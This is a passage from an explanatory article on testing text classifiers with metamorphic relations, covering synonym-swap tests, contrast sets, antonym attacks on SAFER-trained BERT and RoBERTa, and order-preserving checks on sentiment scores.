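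The raw score also gives developers a bad incentive. With this word list, a perfect classifier scores 5%, and the only way to score lower is to ignore some real differences in meaning. Before relying on such a score, a buyer should ask for the word list, the corrected rate and a random sample of the violations.

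## What a passed test does not show

A classifier that answers "positive" to every text never violates the relation, because its answer never changes. Its raw violation rate is even lower than that of a perfect classifier, which would have 500 violations in the test with 10,000 pairs described above. Discarding the false violations only makes the two equal, with zero violations each.

*Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training* (Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru, 2024) points out the same problem for image classifiers. One of the paper's own networks passed 100% of its metamorphic tests with an accuracy of 6%. Guessing would have scored 5%, because there were 100 classes and an answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's top five. The exact figures mean little because the experiment used only about 60 images, by the paper's description, but the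 result still shows that a network can pass every test and be little better than guessing.

A tester can catch a constant classifier without any labels by counting how often it predicts each class. Overall accuracy may not reveal it, because always answering "positive" is right 80% of the time on a site where 80% of reviews are positive. Counting classes would miss a useless classifier that called reviews of more than 50 words negative and all others positive, since it would use both classes. That classifier would still pass the synonym test whenever the program replaced each chosen word with exactly one word, because the review's length would stay the same.

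### Wrong answers that stay wrong

Few classifiers in use are that bad, but the same thing happens with individual texts. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "isn't" no weight and therefore calls "The film isn't worth the ticket" positive. Replacing "film" with "movie" doesn't remove the cause of the mistake, so the classifier will probably answer "positive" again and the pair will pass. In Cho and colleagues' test, a quarter of all synonym pairs passed even though the classifier's original answer was wrong.

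A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) measures stability and correctness separately. It also reports that different language models gave broadly similar answers to its logic questions, although none did well. Comparing two classifiers may therefore not reveal stable mistakes, because both may make the same ones. Checking answers against labels is the dependable way to find these mistakes, and a few hundred labelled texts are enough for a rough estimate of how common they are.

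### Keeping an answer that should change

Some small edits change a text's true class. A classifier that keeps its answer after such an edit shows excessive invariance. The synonym test can't detect this, because it uses only replacements that leave the true class unchanged.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call an edited text "obstinate" if the edit changes the correct answer but the classifier keeps its old one, and "fickle" if the classifier wrongly changes its answer. In one of their examples, BERT judges whether two questions ask the same thing. It correctly matched "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" with another question about the main difference. When the researchers changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of the two, BERT still called the questions duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

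*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes a systematic way to look for shortcuts that go undetected because of gaps in standard test data. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one sentence follows from the other. A classifier can learn to rule out that answer whenever "cat" appears and still score well, because the test data has the same gap. Replacing some other word with a synonym wouldn't expose the shortcut.

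A contrast set is a group of texts that experts make by editing one test text slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. Editors made one negative IMDB review positive partly by changing "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" to "creates a deep connection". They worked without seeing a classifier's answers, to avoid targeting one program's quirks. For many datasets, about a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 edited texts.

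Gardner and colleagues also defined a strict measure, contrast consistency, under which a classifier passes a contrast set only if it gets every text in the set right. A classifier that always answers "positive" therefore fails any set that contains a negative text. The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, and leading models performed up to 25% worse on the edited texts than on the originals. If a two-class classifier gets the original right but an edited text of the opposite class wrong, it has kept an answer it should have changed.

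Passing the test doesn't prove much. Gardner and colleagues note that contrast sets can show that a model's boundary between classes is wrong but can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can label every text near the original.

### Whether synonym training makes this worse

Training a classifier to be stable under synonym swaps could plausibly increase excessive invariance. The training treats texts as interchangeable if their words have similar vectors, but similar vectors don't guarantee the same class. An antonym's vector can be closer to the original word's vector than a good synonym's is. A classifier that learns to keep its answer for every swap within a certain distance will therefore keep it for some swaps that change the correct class.

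Chen and colleagues tested this on BERT and RoBERTa with two tasks, inference and spotting duplicate questions. They trained each network once normally and once with *SAFER*'s method, which randomly replaces words with synonyms. They then attacked the networks in two ways. In the first, they searched for synonym replacements that changed a correct answer when it should have stayed the same. In the second, they replaced a single word with its WordNet antonym, and the attack succeeded if the network kept its old answer. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

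| Task and network | Synonyms, ordinary training | Synonyms, *SAFER* training | Opposites, ordinary training | Opposites, *SAFER* training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, BERT | 36.6 | 10.6 | 57.5 | 63.3 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 30.9 | 10.0 | 55.9 | 67.2 |
| Duplicate questions, BERT | 21.2 | 4.8 | 44.9 | 50.1 |
| Duplicate questions, RoBERTa | 18.9 | 4.9 | 40.5 | 46.1 |

In all four rows, the networks became much more stable under synonyms and somewhat worse at detecting opposites. Accuracy on the ordinary test data barely changed, except for a 1.6-point drop for RoBERTa on inference. A tester who looked only at accuracy and the synonym test would have recommended the *SAFER* networks. So the slightly higher accuracies that Li, Cohn and Baldwin got from synonym training don't rule out worse detection of opposites.

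The percentages for opposites are probably too high, because an opposite doesn't always change the right answer. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a text says the weather is great and that "we should go out and have fun". Changing "great" to "bad" hardly affects whether outdoor activities follow from the text. This matters less for the comparison between the two kinds of training, since models trained either way faced the same kind of attack.

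The choice of synonyms raises a bigger doubt. They came from GloVe vectors that had not been adjusted to keep opposites apart, so some of the "synonyms" in training may have been opposites. Training on those would teach the fault that the experiment measured, and the paper doesn't separate this cause from the general one. The effect also depends on the training method. A2T produced no clear rise in the success of the attack that swaps in opposites, and for BERT on duplicate questions that attack succeeded less often after A2T training (36.3%). When the attack added or removed a negation instead, *SAFER* training made models more vulnerable on duplicate questions but not noticeably so on inference.

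There is therefore good evidence that synonym training can have this side effect, but weaker evidence that it usually does. Both tasks compare two sentences, so it's also uncertain how well the result applies to classifying single reviews.

Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by also training on antonyms. Their method moves the network's representation of a text closer to that of its synonym version and away from that of its antonym version. For BERT on natural language inference, the better of their two variants lowered the success rate of antonym attacks to 34.3%. Synonym attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 10.6% after *SAFER* training, so this network would look worse than the *SAFER* one on the synonym test alone.

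### Language models that miss a changed word

Large language models can also be too stable. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six leading models programming problems with small edits and ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original problems. Flipping a single quantifier (a word such as "all" or "some") changed the task, but only 54% of the programs reacted to the change. The versions built for reasoning reacted less often than the ordinary versions.

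After 90% of the problem text was deleted, the programs still passed the original tests in 85% of cases, probably because the models had seen many of the problems in training and reproduced a familiar solution. When the edit only inflated the wording with jargon, 56% of the programs passed. The same models could therefore overlook an edit that mattered and fail after one that seems to matter less.

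The result comes from mid-2025 models that were writing programs, not classifying text, but it is still relevant to anyone who tests a language model on a public collection such as IMDB. If the model has memorized a review and its label, it can give the right class for every synonym version without relying much on the words in the input. Testing on recent, unpublished reviews avoids this problem.

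### The objection to testing by word substitution

In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) object to defining robustness by word substitution at all, mainly because substitution covers very little of what people do with language. A classifier that correctly handles "the movie was good", "the film was good" and "the film was nice" may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller", which says much the same with none of the same words. Each rare word or construction seldom appears, but together they are common, so a classifier will keep meeting phrasings that no list of substitutes covers. They also object that a substitute may not fit the task, since "good" and "bad" often have similar vectors.

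They propose semantic robustness instead. A tester chooses a linguistic phenomenon, such as negation, and a rule that generates texts containing it, with known labels. If *p* is the classifier's ordinary performance and *p*′ its average performance on the generated texts, the classifier is robust to that rule if

*p*′ ≥ *p* − τ

where τ is a small tolerance. Unlike the equivalence property, this requires right answers and not just matching ones, so a constant classifier has no special advantage.

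In one experiment, the texts were built from sentence templates. One template says that a film is not boring, or not some other bad thing, and has the label "positive". Accuracy on ordinary film-review sentences did not reveal a large difference in how well the models handled these negation texts. Small convolutional networks classified 91% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 40% of the negation texts, while BERT classified 90% of the ordinary sentences and 79% of the negation texts correctly.

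La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also trained small networks with interval bounds and conclude that this kind of robustness doesn't help with mixed sentiment or negation, but their results are less clear-cut. On texts with mixed sentiment, the accuracy of one type of network fell from 47% to below 30%, while on negation another type rose from 38% to about 50%, which is still no better than guessing. The bounds covered shifts of at most 0.01 in each number of a word's vector, in a vector space about 3.17 across. A region that small may contain no other word, so the experiment provides little evidence about training on real synonyms.

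A tester who has swapped a few nouns and adjectives should report how often the class changed under those swaps, and shouldn't call the classifier robust to rewording. The test is still useful, because a classifier that changes its answer when "movie" replaces "film" has made a mistake by any definition, and a tester can look for such mistakes with little effort on thousands of new texts after every update. Templates are also narrow, because they contain only the sentence patterns that somebody thought of. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska show that a substitution test can be written as one of their rules, so a tester can treat it as one check among several.

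### When the classifier has practised on the same synonyms

A pass also means less if the classifier was trained on the same substitutes that appear in the test. In the *SAFER* experiment above, the training and the attack used the same synonym sets. The drop from 36.6% to 10.6% for BERT shows that the training worked for those synonyms, but not how the classifier handles others.

A network that improves on the kinds of change it was trained on may simply have learned those changes. Mostafa and colleagues repeatedly tested image classifiers, retrained them on the kinds of change they had failed on, and tested them again with changes from the same pool. For images in ten classes, the average pass rate was 84.75% with this retraining and 75.75% without it, but accuracy fell from 67.5% to 63.25%. An answer counted as accurate if the right class was among the network's top five, so guessing would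 give 50%. For images in 100 classes, the average pass rate was 72.5% with or without retraining.

A classifier can also pass because it was trained with the same faulty synonym list used to test it. If the list wrongly allows "crummy" to replace "cheap" in a sentiment task, the classifier learns that error in training and the test counts it as a pass. If the classifier had not been trained with the list, the bad entry would have caused a false violation, which somebody might have noticed.

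To find out whether the stability extends to new words, the developers have to hold some words out of training:

1. Assign every word on the list at random to a training half or a test half.
2. Train only with swaps in which both words belong to the training half.
3. Test only with swaps in which both words belong to the test half, on texts that weren't used in training.
4. Drop the swaps that cross from one half to the other.

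About a quarter of the swaps remain for training and a quarter for testing. Keeping whole groups of linked synonyms together would waste fewer swaps, but this fails for a large vocabulary because, as Jia and colleagues found, following the links can join thousands of words into one group.

Testing with synonyms from a source that wasn't used in training is a stronger check. If the training used WordNet, the test can use a handwritten list, leaving out any swaps that are also in WordNet. The two sources have different kinds of bad entries, so the classifier can't pass by having learned WordNet's errors.

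The tester should report practised and held-out words separately. If training lowers the violation rate from 5.0% to 1.0% for practised words but only from 5.0% to 4.5% for held-out words, the classifier has learned the practised words and little else. If the held-out rate had fallen to 1.5%, the training would have taught it something more general. Someone who tests a finished product usually can't find out which synonyms its developers used, so a new handmade list is safer than a well-known public one.

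### Requiring the class to change

The most direct check for excessive invariance is a relation that requires the class to change after the edit. The tester replaces an opinion word with its opposite, or adds or removes a negation. With two classes, a pair passes only if the predicted class changes. The table shows how three invented classifiers label six short texts. The first always predicts "positive", the second makes a single mistake, and a programming error swaps the two labels of the third.

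| Text | True class | Constant | One mistake | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The staff were friendly | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| The staff were amiable | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| The staff were hostile | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| The room was filthy | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| The room was grimy | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |
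| The room was spotless | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| **Synonym pairs passed** | | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| **Opposite pairs passed** | | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| **Right answers** | | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The test compares "friendly" with its synonym "amiable" and its opposite "hostile", and "filthy" with its synonym "grimy" and its opposite "spotless". A classifier that gives every text the same label passes all the synonym comparisons, so on those alone it looks better than a classifier that makes a single mistake on these words. It fails the comparisons with opposites, where the label should change. A classifier with its two labels swapped passes both kinds of comparison but gets every text wrong. Both kinds compare the classifier's answers only with each other, so the tester needs at least a few labelled texts to detect the swap.

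Harel-Canada and colleagues compared changes that alter a text's label with changes that keep it, using BERT classifiers for six datasets and 480,000 test texts. The label-altering changes caused more misclassifications on five of the datasets. This supports using label-altering changes, but that group included texts made by mixing two classes, so the result isn't about opposites and negation alone.

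Class-changing edits are harder to automate than synonym swaps. Gardner and colleagues recommend that people write them, because a program that could reliably move a text into another class would nearly have to be able to do the task already. A program can also easily produce odd sentences, as in Karanam and Bhargav's negation test. Long reviews are especially difficult, because a review with one compliment turned into a complaint may still be positive if five other compliments remain. Short texts with a single opinion work best. If the task includes a "neutral" class, the tester also has to decide whether "not excellent" counts as negative or neutral.

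### Comparing two reviews

Manino and colleagues devised a test for cases where nobody knows how an edit should affect the sentiment. It takes two source inputs and adds the same text to both. If *s* is the score for "positive", the relation is

*s*(*y*₁) < *s*(*y*₂) ⇒ *s*(*y*₁′) < *s*(*y*₂′)

When the tester adds the same text to two reviews, the one that scored lower before must still score lower afterwards. Suppose two reviews score 0.70 and 0.80, then 0.77 and 0.74 after the tester puts "Thank you." in front of both. The order has reversed, so the pair violates this requirement, although both reviews are still positive and would pass the equivalence property.

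A classifier that gives every text the same score doesn't gain from this relation, because no review ever scores lower than another and the tester has no valid pairs to count.

Manino and colleagues ran the test on a RoBERTa sentiment model with all pairs from 10,605 film reviews. Their total of over 112 million matches 10,605 squared, so it seems to count each pair in both orders, which would leave about 56 million different pairs. They tried six additions:

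| Added text | Position | Violations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| My friends were happy, though. | End | 10.0 |
| Anyway, the sound of the rain outside was soothing. | End | 9.0 |
| As always: popcorn and coke make everything better! | End | 7.8 |
| Thank you. | Start | 6.8 |
| I watched this movie with my brother. | Start | 5.7 |
| Here is my review: | Start | 4.5 |

The paper describes the model's behaviour as fairly systematic. All three texts added at the end caused more violations than those added at the start, but no text was tried in both positions, so the difference may be due to the wording of the texts rather than their position.

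Some of the violations may not be errors. "My friends were happy, though" fits after a complaint, but after praise it suggests that the reviewer wasn't happy. It can shift the scores of two reviews by different amounts, so a good model might change their order. The relation also has no minimum gap, so two glowing reviews that score 0.998 and 0.999 count as a violation if they swap order. A tester who uses the relation should choose additions like "Here is my review:" and skip pairs whose scores are nearly equal.

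Manino and colleagues also counted the violations for each review. They print examples of the reviews with the most and the fewest violations, and the model misclassified all of them. One that it wrongly called positive, "This isn't a 'Friday' worth waiting for", had violations in 26.9% of its pairs. Another, about a "wretched work" that "falls flat", was also called positive but had no violations. Its score was probably so high that no addition could move it below other reviews. If so, the model's most confident mistakes would be the hardest to find by checking for consistency. Manino and colleagues advise testers to run ordinary tests with labelled texts as well.
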